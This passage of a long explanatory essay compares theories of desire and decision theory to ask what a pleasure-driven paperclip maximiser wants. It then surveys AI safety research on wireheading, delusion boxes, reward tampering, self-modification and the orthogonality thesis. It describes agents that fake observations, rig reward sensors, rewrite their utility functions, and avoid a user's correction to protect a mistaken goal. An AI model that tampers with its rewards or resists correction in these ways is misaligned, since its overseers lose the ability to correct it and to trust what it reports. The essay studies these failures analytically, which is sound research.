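One of Smithies's arguments concerns how we know what we want. A person wondering whether they want another glass of wine can imagine having it and notice that the thought is pleasant. If that pleasure is the desire, they know what they want by knowing how they feel. If desires are dispositions to act, it is less clear how people know their own desires except by inferring them from evidence, as they do with other people's. A motivational theorist can answer that we have more evidence in our own case, since we can observe our feelings as well as our behaviour. Smithies replies that we often don't seem to be inferring anything. This is somewhat plausible as a description of human beings, but a creature without such feelings might still have desires, and it might know about them in some other way or not know about them at all.

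Smithies also argues that our ultimate desires always give us some reason to act. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who tries to turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't do it to hear anything, and it looks pointless even from his own point of view. Smithies concludes that the man acts without desire, because he takes no pleasure in the thought of a radio being on.

The calculating agent resembles this man, with paperclips in place of radios. It plans far better than he does, but better planning wouldn't obviously make his project less pointless to him. Someone could resist the conclusion by denying that all ultimate desires provide reasons, as Smithies acknowledges several prominent philosophers do. The premise also matters much less for predicting what the machine will do than for judging whether it has any reason to do it.

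The theories disagree most sharply about a case that Smithies adapts from David Lewis. A madman holds his hand over a flame and feels the same awful pain that we would, but his wiring is crossed, and the pain makes him keep his hand there. Smithies thinks the madman wants the pain to stop. A similar machine might hate the thought of paperclips, hate it more the more paperclips there are, and always take the option it finds most horrible. On the hedonic theory, this machine wants a world without paperclips and does everything it can to prevent one. That may well describe its feelings correctly, but anybody living near it would need to know that it is going to make paperclips.

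Critics object that the hedonic theory implies too many desires in some cases and too few in others. A person may enjoy a fantasy of leaving work and family to live alone in the woods without seeming to want it. Smithies answers that they do want it a little, but want other things much more. For the objection that the theory implies too few desires, Smithies discusses Fred Feldman's example of Bob, who has to walk a long way in the heat to buy beer. Bob may not enjoy the thought of the walk for its own sake, but it can please him as a means to the beer. A factory can please the pleasure-guided agent in the same way. If the walk doesn't please Bob even as a means, Smithies says, he takes it without wanting to.

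Smithies says the same about a person who does their duty because they believe it is right but takes no pleasure in the thought of it. The theory therefore allows purposeful action without desire, so the calculating agent can have paperclips as its terminal goal even if it doesn't desire them.

### Pleasure explained by desire

Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, explains pleasure in terms of desire. Heathwood finds no single feeling shared by a massage, the warmth of the sun and the smell of fresh bread, and argues that they are all pleasant because the person wants to be having them. The same idea explains why pleasure and pain are opposites, since wanting something and wanting it not to happen are opposites. A difference in how they feel would not be enough to explain this, because middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo feel different without being opposites.

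The desire has to be for the sensation itself. Someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting, because it shows the alcohol is working, but the sting isn't a pleasure.

Suppose the pleasure-guided agent has a pleasant sensation when it thinks of the factory. On Heathwood's account, the sensation is pleasant because the agent, while having it, wants to have it for its own sake. The agent therefore wants at least one thing besides paperclips, so Uni is partly right. But the agent already has this sensation while it deliberates, so wanting it can't explain why the agent then builds anything.

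Combining Heathwood's account with the motivational theory creates a further problem. The machine does nothing to get or keep its pleasant sensations, as in the button case. If it has no disposition to pursue them, then it doesn't want them on the motivational theory, and so they aren't pleasures on Heathwood's account. The pleasure-guided agent would be impossible as described. Heathwood avoids this result by leaving desire undefined and treating it as favouring something, an attitude we can take even towards the past.

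Heathwood distinguishes sensory pleasure from being pleased that something is so, which need not involve any pleasant sensation. For example, Heathwood reports being pleased that the Red Sox won the World Series without feeling one. In later work, which Smithies quotes, Heathwood analyses being pleased about something as wanting it to be so and believing that it is. On this analysis, if the calculating agent wants paperclips, it would be pleased to learn that the factory had made a million of them, although it would feel nothing.

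Smithies objects with the case of Barbara, who is watching a game on television in a bar. She wants to go on watching, knows that she is watching, and asks the bartender not to change the channel, but depression has left her numb and she feels no pleasure. The objection is convincing if pleasure is something we feel, as it is by definition in the pleasure-guided agent. In any case, one cannot accept both reductions, because if pleasure consists in a kind of desire, explaining that desire as a disposition to feel pleasure is circular.

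### Wanting as what drives learning

Smithies and Heathwood rely largely on imagined cases, whereas Carolyn Morillo and Timothy Schroeder looked for desire in the brain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, both thought that a single dopamine-releasing system is the common cause of the things we associate with desire. They disagreed about what its activity amounts to.

*The Reward Event and Motivation* (Morillo, 1990) argues that desires are episodes of pleasure. Morillo reasons that the release of dopamine is pleasure, that it starts action together with belief, and that starting action is what desires do. The pleasure-guided agent has desires of this kind, since its pleasure moves it to build. But even if a desire is an episode of pleasure, we still don't know what the desire is for. It could be a desire for paperclips, and Moore's argument about the port would apply unchanged.

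Schroeder thought that the reward system's output is a learning signal and that pleasure is one of its effects. Some drugs appear to cause pleasure without acting through this system, which favours Schroeder's view over Morillo's. On Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive learning from rewards. Tan explains in *Can machines have desires?* that such learning strengthens whatever puts a creature in a better position to get the reward again. So the creature wants whatever its reward system treats as a reward, even without the usual effects on action and feeling.

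Schroeder's theory has strange consequences. A being that could neither move nor feel might want sunny days, provided that its representations of sunshine drove the right kind of learning. But the calculating agent wants nothing if it runs on a fixed program and never learns from rewards. It fails Smithies's test too, but for a different reason. Tan welcomes the implication that desire doesn't require feelings, and argues that some reinforcement learning programs could plausibly have desires.

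On Schroeder's theory, what the pleasure-trained agent wants depends on what sets off its learning signal. If paperclips set it off directly, the agent wants paperclips. But suppose shiny wire sets it off, and years of this reward have left the agent with a settled policy of making paperclips, including dull ones. The motivational theory implies that the agent wants paperclips, while Schroeder's implies that it wants shiny wire, because its learning still responds to shiny wire. The motivational theory is more useful for predicting what the agent will do tomorrow, and Schroeder's for predicting how its habits will change over the next ten years.

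### What the numbers in a utility function stand for

Economists have a version of the same dispute. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourism as the view that the terms "preference" and "utility" merely redescribe people's choices. They defend mentalism, the view that these terms refer to something real in the agent, much as physicists take "electron" to refer to something real that they can't see.

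For a behaviourist, two agents that would make the same choices in every possible situation have the same preferences, and there is nothing more to know about what they want. The calculating agent and the pleasure-guided agent have the same utility function, in which more paperclips are better. The scale of the numbers is arbitrary, so the intensity of the pleasure is one of many measures that would work. The pleasure-seeking agent has a different utility function, even if it has made the same choices so far, because it would turn down the miserable factory.

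Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. The economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest shows how this applies to choice. The guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when offered only the medium and the small. No ranking of the apples alone explains both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking approval, or acting on complicated preferences about apples in company. These explanations can fit the same choices, but they describe different states of mind and may lead to different predictions about other occasions. To decide between them, Dietrich and List would allow further choices, verbal reports and sometimes evidence from the brain.

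They borrow a distinction between models that match only an agent's choices and models that also match the process behind those choices. "It maximises paperclips" is a good model of the pleasure-guided agent's choices, but a model that also matched the process would have to include the pleasure.

Mentalism doesn't show that Uni is right, though. Dietrich and List identify preferences by the role they play in motivating action. Felt pleasure plays this role in the pleasure-guided agent, so a mentalist can say that the pleasure is the agent's utility, physically present in the machine. Concluding that the agent values pleasure would be the type error Yudkowsky described.

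Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks that the choice between the two readings depends on our purpose. The mentalist reading is better for describing agents, but we need the behaviourist one to say how they ought to choose. When we ask what a given machine wants, we are asking for a description, so we should use the mentalist reading.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behaviourist reading even for people who want psychological explanations. That reading applies to any consistent chooser, including rats and pigeons, whatever happens inside them. Thoma also points out that the preferences in decision theory are about detailed outcomes, such as drinking coffee on a morning when one isn't late and there is enough left for a flatmate, while ordinary desires are about simpler things, such as coffee. We infer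 the simple desire from a pattern in the detailed preferences. The machine's choices likewise give us preferences between whole outcomes, each with a certain number of paperclips, a certain amount of pleasure and much else, and we explain the pattern in those preferences by saying that the machine wants paperclips.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a choice, which an observer can infer from what the agent chooses. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens. For the pleasure-guided agent, the miserable factory has high decision utility but very low experienced utility. The pleasure-seeking agent tries to make the two match by weighting each option according to the pleasure it expects to experience.

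The pleasure-guided agent is unusual because its decision utility is an experience, the enjoyment of thinking about the factory. But experienced utility, in Kahneman's sense, is how pleasant or unpleasant it is to live with the factory, and the agent gives that no weight.

### When pleasure is only an implementation detail

People who agree with nshepperd might say that the machine's pleasure is only an implementation detail. The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to make such claims precise by distinguishing three levels at which we can explain an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the representations and procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For example, a cash register adds numbers by applying a particular method to a particular kind of numeral, and that method could run on gears or transistors.

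The calculating agent and the pleasure-guided agent are the same at Marr's top level, since both find the option with the most expected paperclips. The first represents the result as a number and the second as a feeling. For the pleasure-seeking agent, pleasure is part of the top-level description, because the agent computes and maximises expected pleasure. In the pleasure-trained agent, past pleasure helps explain why the agent now computes what it does, but pleasure may play no part in the current computation.

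Calling pleasure only an implementation detail means that the machine would make the same choice in every situation if we replaced the feeling with a number or a colour. That is true of the pleasure-guided agent by definition, but it might be false of a real machine built to the same plan, because its pleasure might not track the number of paperclips perfectly. Suppose the thought of a million paperclips already feels as good to it as anything can. The machine would then be indifferent between a million and a billion, and would no longer be a paperclip maximiser.

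Even then, the feeling is an implementation detail only with respect to what the machine computes. Smithies would say that replacing the feeling with a number removes the desire, even though every choice stays the same. Marr's levels can't settle whether the desire is gone, because they classify explanations of what a system does, and Smithies denies that desire consists in what a system does.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question by considering how an observer predicts behaviour. An observer who takes the intentional stance towards something treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. The observer can instead take the physical stance and predict its behaviour from its physical make-up. Dietrich and List, who draw on Dennett, give the example of a cat that comes into the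 kitchen while its owner is preparing food. We could in principle trace the cat's nerve signals, but it is far easier to say that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. That explanation also lets us predict where the cat will go if the food is moved to the living room.

For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it, a method he calls the intentional stance. We can predict the calculating agent and the pleasure-guided agent equally well by assuming that they want paperclips, so on this view both do. For the pleasure-seeking agent, that assumption works only until making paperclips and getting pleasure require different actions, whereas assuming that it wants pleasure works afterwards as well. An engineer may have to drop the intentional stance when a machine malfunctions. If the pleasure-guided agent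 suddenly starts making drawing pins, we can say that it has changed its mind about what is worth having, but we would have to examine its wiring to find out why.

What each agent wants for its own sake therefore varies with the theory:

| Theory | Calculating agent | Pleasure-guided agent | Pleasure-trained agent | Pleasure-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivational theory | Paperclips: it does whatever it believes will make more | Paperclips: it has the same disposition | Paperclips: training has left it disposed to make them | Pleasure: it makes paperclips only while it expects to enjoy them |
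| Smithies's hedonic theory | Nothing: it takes no pleasure in anything it imagines | Paperclips, if its pleasure is in them and the thought of them doesn't merely set it off | Paperclips, if it still enjoys imagining them | Pleasure, if imagining future pleasure pleases it now |
| Morillo's theory | Nothing: it has no episodes of pleasure | Paperclips, if its pleasure is about them | Paperclips, if pleasure about them still moves it to act | Pleasure, if the prospect of pleasure is itself pleasant and moves it |
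| Schroeder's reward theory | Nothing, unless representations of paperclips drive its learning | Unsettled: its definition doesn't mention learning | Whatever sets off its learning signal, which may or may not be paperclips | Pleasure, if representations of pleasure drive its learning |
| Utility as a summary of choices | Paperclips: its choices always follow them | Paperclips: its choices are identical to the calculating agent's | Paperclips, as long as its choices still follow them | Pleasure: its choices follow expected pleasure when the two diverge |
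| Utility as a real inner state | Paperclips: its stored numbers track them | Paperclips: its present pleasure tracks them | Paperclips: the state that training produced tracks them | Pleasure: its forecasts track future pleasure |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Paperclips: assuming this goal predicts what it does | Paperclips: the same assumption predicts it equally well | Paperclips, until its training changes what it pursues | Pleasure: this predicts it even when paperclips no longer please it |

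## Formal models: when the four agents choose alike and when they do not

The theories give different accounts of what the four agents want, but we can calculate what each would do. Suppose each must choose between factory A, factory B and rewiring itself for bliss. Factory A will make 1,000 paperclips and later give the agent 2 units of pleasure. Factory B will make 400 paperclips and give 9 units. Rewiring will make no paperclips and give 100 units. The pleasure-guided agent also has a feeling now about each option, whose strength we can set at the expected number of paperclips divided by 100.

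| Option | Paperclips | Later pleasure | Pleasure-guided agent's feeling now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory A | 1,000 | 2 | 10 |
| Factory B | 400 | 9 | 4 |
| Rewiring | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The calculating agent compares the paperclips and takes factory A. The pleasure-guided agent compares its present feelings and also takes factory A. The pleasure-seeking agent compares the later pleasures and rewires itself, or takes factory B if nobody offers the rewiring. The pleasure-trained agent takes factory A as long as its training leaves it wanting paperclips above all, but that may soon change.

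The last two columns are both amounts of pleasure, but the pleasure-guided agent never adds them, because it already feels its 10 for factory A while it deliberates. An agent that added them would have the mixed goals described earlier, and would score factory A at 12, factory B at 13 and rewiring at 100.

### Why the size of the feeling does not matter

Dividing by 100 was arbitrary. Suppose instead that some strictly increasing function f turns the expected number of paperclips into a feeling, so that more expected paperclips always give a stronger feeling. The option with the most expected paperclips then has the strongest feeling, and the machine therefore makes the same choice from every list of options. Square roots would give feelings of 31.6, 20 and 0, and squares would give 1,000,000, 160,000 and 0, but the machine would choose factory A either way.

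The same proof applies to nshepperd's colour machine, and it makes precise the earlier claim that pleasure can be an implementation detail. It holds only if the feeling depends on the expected number of paperclips and nothing else, and the machine can tell any two different feelings apart. A mind that really ran on feelings could easily break either condition.

### When the implementation shows

A machine can choose between a 50% chance of 1,000 paperclips and a certain 400. The gamble yields 500 paperclips on average, so a paperclip maximiser takes it. A machine that calculates this average first, and then feels pleasure equal to its square root, also gambles, because the square root of 500 is 22.4 and the square root of 400 is only 20. But it might be more natural for a machine with feelings to imagine winning and losing, and average how the two feel. Winning gives it 31.6 units of pleasure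 and losing gives it 0, so the gamble averages 15.8. That is less than the 20 it gets from the certain 400 paperclips, so it takes those instead.

This second machine would give up the gamble for any guaranteed number of paperclips above 250. If its feelings grew with the square of the number, it would err in the other direction and keep the same gamble rather than accept a guaranteed 700. A machine that averages its feelings about outcomes always agrees with the paperclip maximiser only if the feeling rises in a straight line with the number of paperclips.

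Economists would call the square-root machine risk-averse. It cares only about paperclips but fails the strict definition of a paperclip maximiser, and the failure can be hard to spot. Given the first section's choice between a 90% chance of a million paperclips and a certain 200,000, it would build the factory like the other agents, because its expected pleasure is 900 from the factory and 447 from the certain paperclips. Its behaviour also depends on how many choices it considers at once. If it meets the 50% gamble a hundred times and treats each as a separate choice, it plays safe every time and ends up with 40,000 paperclips, while a maximiser can expect 50,000. If it has to decide once for all hundred, it gambles, because its expected pleasure is about 223 from gambling and 200 from playing safe.

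A ceiling on pleasure makes a million paperclips feel the same as a billion, and it also changes how the machine handles risk. Suppose the thought of no paperclips feels like 0, the thought of 1,000 or more feels like 10, and the machine weights its feeling about each outcome by the outcome's probability. A 99% chance of a million paperclips then feels like 9.9, and a certain 1,000 feels like 10. The machine therefore takes the 1,000, giving up 989,000 expected paperclips to avoid a 1% chance of getting none.

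A feeling that always rises with the number of paperclips may still level off too much to be useful. If n paperclips give a feeling of n/(n + 1,000), then 100,000 of them give 0.990 and a billion give just under 1. A machine that cannot detect differences smaller than 0.01 would treat those as equal. An agent may also tamper with its pleasure even when that pleasure has a ceiling. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found that trained agents usually failed at their task when they could reset a capped satisfaction signal, although completing the task brought more reward.

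Moods often leave the machine's choice unchanged. Three extra units of good cheer make factory A feel like 13 and factory B like 7, and a mood that halves every feeling also preserves the order. The choice can change if the mood changes between evaluations. If the machine considers factory A in a gloom that takes off 7 units, and the gloom lifts before it considers factory B, then A feels like 3 and B like 4. Even a steady mood can matter if the machine compares options with a fixed standard. A machine that accepts the first option to feel better than 5 would normally reject factory B, but in the cheerful mood it accepts B if it considers B first.

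Pleasure might also decide which thoughts the machine dwells on. Say it has three equally likely estimates of each factory's output: 900, 1,000 and 1,100 for factory A, and 0, 0 and 1,200 for factory B. The averages are still 1,000 and 400. But if the machine dwells on the most pleasant estimate, A feels like 11 and B like 12. Such a machine tends to favour options it knows little about, because a wider range of estimates is more likely to include a very pleasant one. Uni's person, whose subconscious never quite believes that the suffering is coming, is somewhat like this.

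In an extreme case, the machine would daydream about a billion paperclips and never build anything. The daydream is worthless as a plan, but a machine that picks its next thought by how pleasant it is would choose the daydream over any honest estimate. The pleasure-guided agent avoids this because, by definition, its pleasure ranks only plans. A designer who wanted pleasure to guide its thinking as well would have to make the pleasure of each thought depend on how many paperclips thinking it would lead to, which is often quite different from how many the thought is about.

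Risk aversion, gloom and wishful thinking can each lead a machine to build factory B without making it care about the 9 units of pleasure that B will bring. So if a supposed paperclip maximiser passes up paperclips, that doesn't show it was after pleasure. The miserable factory from the first section is a better test, because a faulty paperclip maximiser would ignore the change in later pleasure as long as its mood and its beliefs about paperclips stayed the same.

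### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study something close to the rewiring option with an imaginary device they call a delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which the agent can program to replace its observations with any others. The agent is an idealised learner based on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every computable world that fits its experience and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run it, but studying such a capable agent means that if it deludes itself, we can't attribute the delusion to a lack of intelligence.

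Their reinforcement-learning agent most resembles the pleasure-seeking agent. Each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, which is the agent's utility. This reward is only a number, although Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that it plays the same role in such agents as pleasure does for a utilitarian. The agent programs the box to show it a reward of 1 at every step.

The agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward for honest work if it does. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward of 1 whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box if P is greater than 1/(2 − r), and may use it at lower values of P. If r is 0.5, being two-thirds sure is enough. If r is 0.9, the agent may need to be about 91% sure.

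Even an agent with no reward to inflate can use the box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a goal instead, but whether it has reached that goal is judged from what it observes. It uses the box whenever faking the right observations is quicker than getting them by acting on the outside world. A machine whose goal was to see a million paperclips could likewise have the box show it a million.

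The delusion box also distinguishes three goals that the engineer in the earlier discussion of Moore couldn't tell apart. A machine whose goal is to have paperclips gains nothing from fake ones. One whose goal is to see paperclips makes itself a picture of them, and one whose goal is to enjoy them pursues the enjoyment directly.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that wants to predict its observations will also use the box, to make them predictable. They make an exception for an agent that seeks knowledge, because it gains nothing from observations it invented itself. They present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems.

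The paper also considers a world that can alter the agent's code and turn it into a simpleton that gets no reward. In this simplified setting, an ideal reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its own code intact. It already has the maximum reward, so it can only ensure that the reward continues. The pleasure-seeking agent might likewise spend its years of bliss protecting the mechanism that produces it.

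### Utility computed from a model of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes a remedy that doesn't require every agent to seek knowledge. The agent first infers a model of the world from everything it has done and observed, then computes its utility from the state of the modelled world. Hibbard can't see his dogs, for example, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. Watching a film would change what he sees but not that belief, because he knows films are make-believe.

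One of the paper's two formal examples amounts to guessing the position of a switch. The switch keeps its setting for four steps and then resets at random. The agent scores a point for each correct prediction of the next setting, and it can replace its observations with anything it likes. If it leaves them unaltered, it is certain of three steps in every four and has to guess the other, so its average score is 0.875. If it fakes them, it loses track of the switch and its average falls to 0.5. If the points had depended on the agent's observations instead, it could have faked a perfect score.

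For the other example, Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the delusion box. There is no general proof, and the argument depends on the agent needing information. Hibbard points out that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned how everything worked would have no reason to keep watching. It would also gain nothing by deluding itself, so it would presumably be indifferent between the two. The designer also has to describe the goal in a way that matches something in the model the agent learns, which requires some prior knowledge of the world.

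If we replace the computed utility with a feeling, Hibbard's agent becomes the pleasure-guided agent. The prospect of using a box that shows it paperclips doesn't please it, as long as its model includes the box and so predicts no extra paperclips. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) uses the same idea to explain why Hibbard doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts that addiction would ruin things he cares about now, including his health and family. The note adds that agents with bad models have simpler problems than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

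Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the contrast as two formulas for the value of an action a, where s is a resulting state of the world and r is a reward:

- Reward agent: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r
- Utility agent: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(s)

The reward agent adds up the rewards it might receive, weighted by their probabilities. The utility agent adds up the utilities of the states it might bring about, and its formula does not include r. Everitt and Hutter connect this difference with Nozick's machine, which offers a life of pleasant delusions. The reward agent would enter the machine, but the utility agent would not. An ideally intelligent agent need not use the reward formula. AIXI originally maximised reward, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it to a broad class of utility functions.

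Everitt and Hutter also describe an agent that treats reward as evidence of what is worth wanting, much as a person might take their enjoyment of a job as a sign that it suits them. None of our four agents uses pleasure this way. The simplest version of this agent is no improvement on the reward agent, because it values every action identically. It accepts any reward as accurate evidence, so it has every reason to manipulate that evidence.

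Their solution is to forbid any action after which the agent would predict different rewards from those its beliefs about value lead it to expect. An agent that has rigged its sensor is almost certain of getting the top reward, so the rule forbids the rigging if the agent's beliefs about value don't imply that the resulting state is that good. They prove that, with this restriction, reward drops out of the formula and only the agent's beliefs about states and their value remain. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and gets one reward. It is still partly an open question how to design beliefs that meet the proof's conditions.

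### Judging the future by an old goal or a new one

An agent that can rewrite its own program could change what it wants, in addition to changing what it sees with a delusion box. The commenter in the 2011 thread who imagined a machine replacing its utility function with an enormous number saw that the outcome depends on which function the machine uses to judge the replacement. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turn this observation into three definitions and prove a theorem about each. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board.

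A paperclip version shows how the definitions differ. Suppose utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, making paperclips gives 0.5 per step, and each step counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before. Making paperclips is then worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 5 in total. The machine can also rewrite its utility function to always return 1, after which it will have no reason to make paperclips and will make none.

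| Value function | Whose utility function scores the future | How the agent expects to act later | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The later agent's | As it now plans | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present agent's | As it now plans | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present agent's | As the later agent will choose | 5 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, since no plan can be worth more than 10. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that the rewrite will affect its behaviour, so it is indifferent to making it and may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts out choosing perfectly, each later version will serve the original goal as well as the original agent would have. It may still rewrite other parts of itself, for instance to run faster.

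These theorems make the strong assumptions that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utilities depend on the modifications themselves. The realistic agent's theorem also covers only changes to the agent. It leaves open whether the chess program would tamper with the board so that it appeared to be winning, which is the problem that the delusion box represents.

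"Hedonistic" is a slightly misleading name, because these agents need not feel anything. A calculating machine would be hedonistic in this sense if it scored the future with whatever utility function it would have by then. A pleasure-seeking agent, by contrast, can be realistic. Its utility function counts its own pleasure, so rewiring itself for bliss scores 100 by its current goal, and that goal doesn't change. If we offered to make its utility function always return the maximum without making it feel any better, it would refuse in order to protect its goal, as a realistic paperclip maximiser would.

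The pleasure-guided agent is realistic if its feeling about an option reflects how it will behave afterwards. Suppose someone offers to alter it so that the thought of drawing pins pleases it most. It foresees a future without paperclips, which doesn't please it, so it declines. Its present feelings lead it to refuse changes it can foresee, but someone could still alter those feelings in secret.

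Even a realistic agent may drift if it doesn't choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers an agent whose every choice may fall short of the best by up to a small amount, ε. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the worst-case loss at step t is ε/γ^(t − 1), capped at the most the agent could have gained. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss could be 0.07 at step 20, and by step 67 the agent could lose everything it could have gained. This can happen because the agent discounts the future, so a change that will eventually be disastrous may count as only a small mistake when the agent makes it.

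An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong values or beliefs doesn't deteriorate in this way. With an error of 0.01 in its utility function, its worst-case loss stays at 0.2. A wavering mood is therefore more dangerous than it looked in the choice between factories, where it lost the machine 600 paperclips. If the machine can rewrite itself, a bad moment could make it lose its goal.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will meet them. It may be hard to tell in advance which agents will. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), no general algorithm can decide whether a property like safety will survive an agent's next change to itself, though this doesn't mean the property will be lost.

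### A goal that fades

The pleasure-trained agent's goal can change even if nobody decides to change it. Let v be the strength of its desire for paperclips and p the pleasure it gets from them in each round of production. After each round, the desire moves halfway towards the pleasure:

v ← v + 0.5(p − v)

If v starts at 10 and paperclips stop giving any pleasure, the desire falls to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. Suppose the agent also has a steady desire of strength 3.5 for drawing pins. After two rounds without pleasure, it starts making drawing pins.

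An agent that foresaw this, and judged the future realistically by its present priorities, would have a reason to prevent it. Factory A gives 2 units of pleasure a round, so the desire falls from 10 to 6, then 4, then 3. The agent makes 3,000 paperclips in three rounds and then switches to drawing pins. Factory B gives 9 units, which keeps the desire above 9 indefinitely. At 400 paperclips a round, B overtakes A in the eighth round. If paperclips are its priority over the long run, the agent should prefer B, even though it makes fewer a round.

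To an observer it would look just like the pleasure-seeking agent, giving up 600 paperclips a round for a factory it enjoys more. It could do better by alternating between the factories, which keeps the desire above 4.3 and makes 700 paperclips a round on average. But it would do best by switching off the training and building factory A every time. Offering both agents the chance to switch off the training would distinguish them, because the pleasure-seeking agent would go on choosing B whether or not the training continued.

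An agent can plan ahead and still have no reason to guard its goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares two agents that both judge the future by their present reward function. One takes into account that its later self may pursue something else, so it has a reason to keep the function as it is. The other plans as if its present function will govern everything it does later, even if it won't, so it has no reason to protect or change the function.

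In their example, an agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the agent passes by. An agent that plans for changes to its reward function avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while an agent that ignores them walks past, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. A pleasure-trained agent that ignored changes would build factory A three times and then switch to drawing pins, without doing anything to prevent the switch.

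The results depend on three assumptions: the reward function doesn't directly affect the world, it carries no information about how the world will change, and it doesn't reward its own preservation or alteration. Each assumption could fail. For example, an agent might change its goal to persuade others that it will cooperate.

Since goal-guarding depends on design, a designer may be able to remove it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to change a goal so that the agent is willing to accept updates. Protecting a goal may also harm the agent in other ways. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that changes an agent makes to improve its performance can damage its ability to learn later.

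### Is the goal only on the map?

All these agents calculate with something inside themselves, which suggests an objection to the whole approach. A commenter named Dmytry raised it in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong discussion of the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Dmytry argued that practical AI systems have goals defined on their internal representations rather than on the world itself, and that for such a system "wireheading is a valid solution to the goal".

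Dmytry argues that the machine searches for an action that makes some internal test come out true. It can do this by making the paperclips, by feeding the test false information, or by altering the test. The machine has no reason to avoid the last two, which people may regard as cheating, unless its designers have ruled them out. On this view, a paperclip maximiser that runs on pleasure would be no worse off than one that runs on numbers, because both would be pursuing a state of their own machinery rather than paperclips.

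Another commenter, cousin_it, replied with the example of a program that searches for a number that solves an equation. Printing a certain number might damage the computer and change the stored equation to one that the number solves. The program wouldn't stop at that number, because the number doesn't solve the equation the program is working on now. The realistic agent judges a rewrite in the same way. Vladimir_Nesov answered the point about false information by arguing that a good map of the world includes the machine and the machine's own map. It therefore has one entry for the paperclips and another for the machine's record of them, and a goal can refer to either.

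These replies reach the same conclusion as Soares's parable of the stamp-collecting robot. They don't show that a machine will get the right kind of goal without careful design, and Dmytry's warning is fair for a machine that predicts how its own test will come out later and tries to make it come out true. cousin_it's program thinks for a while, produces one answer and stops, so it is easier to analyse than a machine that acts continually and changes as it learns. AIXI is no guide to that kind of machine. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the original version of AIXI assumes that nothing in the world can overwrite its way of choosing.

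A goal that refers to the agent's beliefs can also go wrong when the way those beliefs are stored changes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a system that stores 90% confidence in one possibility as the pair (0.9, 0.1). If further training reverses the order of the pair, a reward function written for the old order will encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. Basing reward on beliefs works only if the reward function still decodes them correctly and the beliefs keep track of the task.

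Dmytry also asked whether the machine could distinguish two situations in the world that look the same on its map. By definition, it couldn't. As Dmytry suggested earlier, a machine with a crude idea of paperclips might put one in a box of mirrors and count an infinite number. That machine is wrong about how many paperclips there are, and it would abandon the box if it learned about mirrors. If it only wanted a high count, learning about mirrors would make no difference.

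## Whether knowing pleasure would change the goal: the dispute over orthogonality

Learning about pleasure might change a paperclip maximiser's goal, although learning about mirrors would not. Some people think the calculating agent, which feels nothing, could not go on caring only about paperclips if it came to understand what agony and bliss are like for the creatures that feel them.

That view conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the thesis as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final (or terminal) goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about making paperclips. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom notes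 that giving a superintelligent machine a goal of our choice might still be very hard. He also allows a few exceptions, since a very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to become stupid may not remain intelligent for long.

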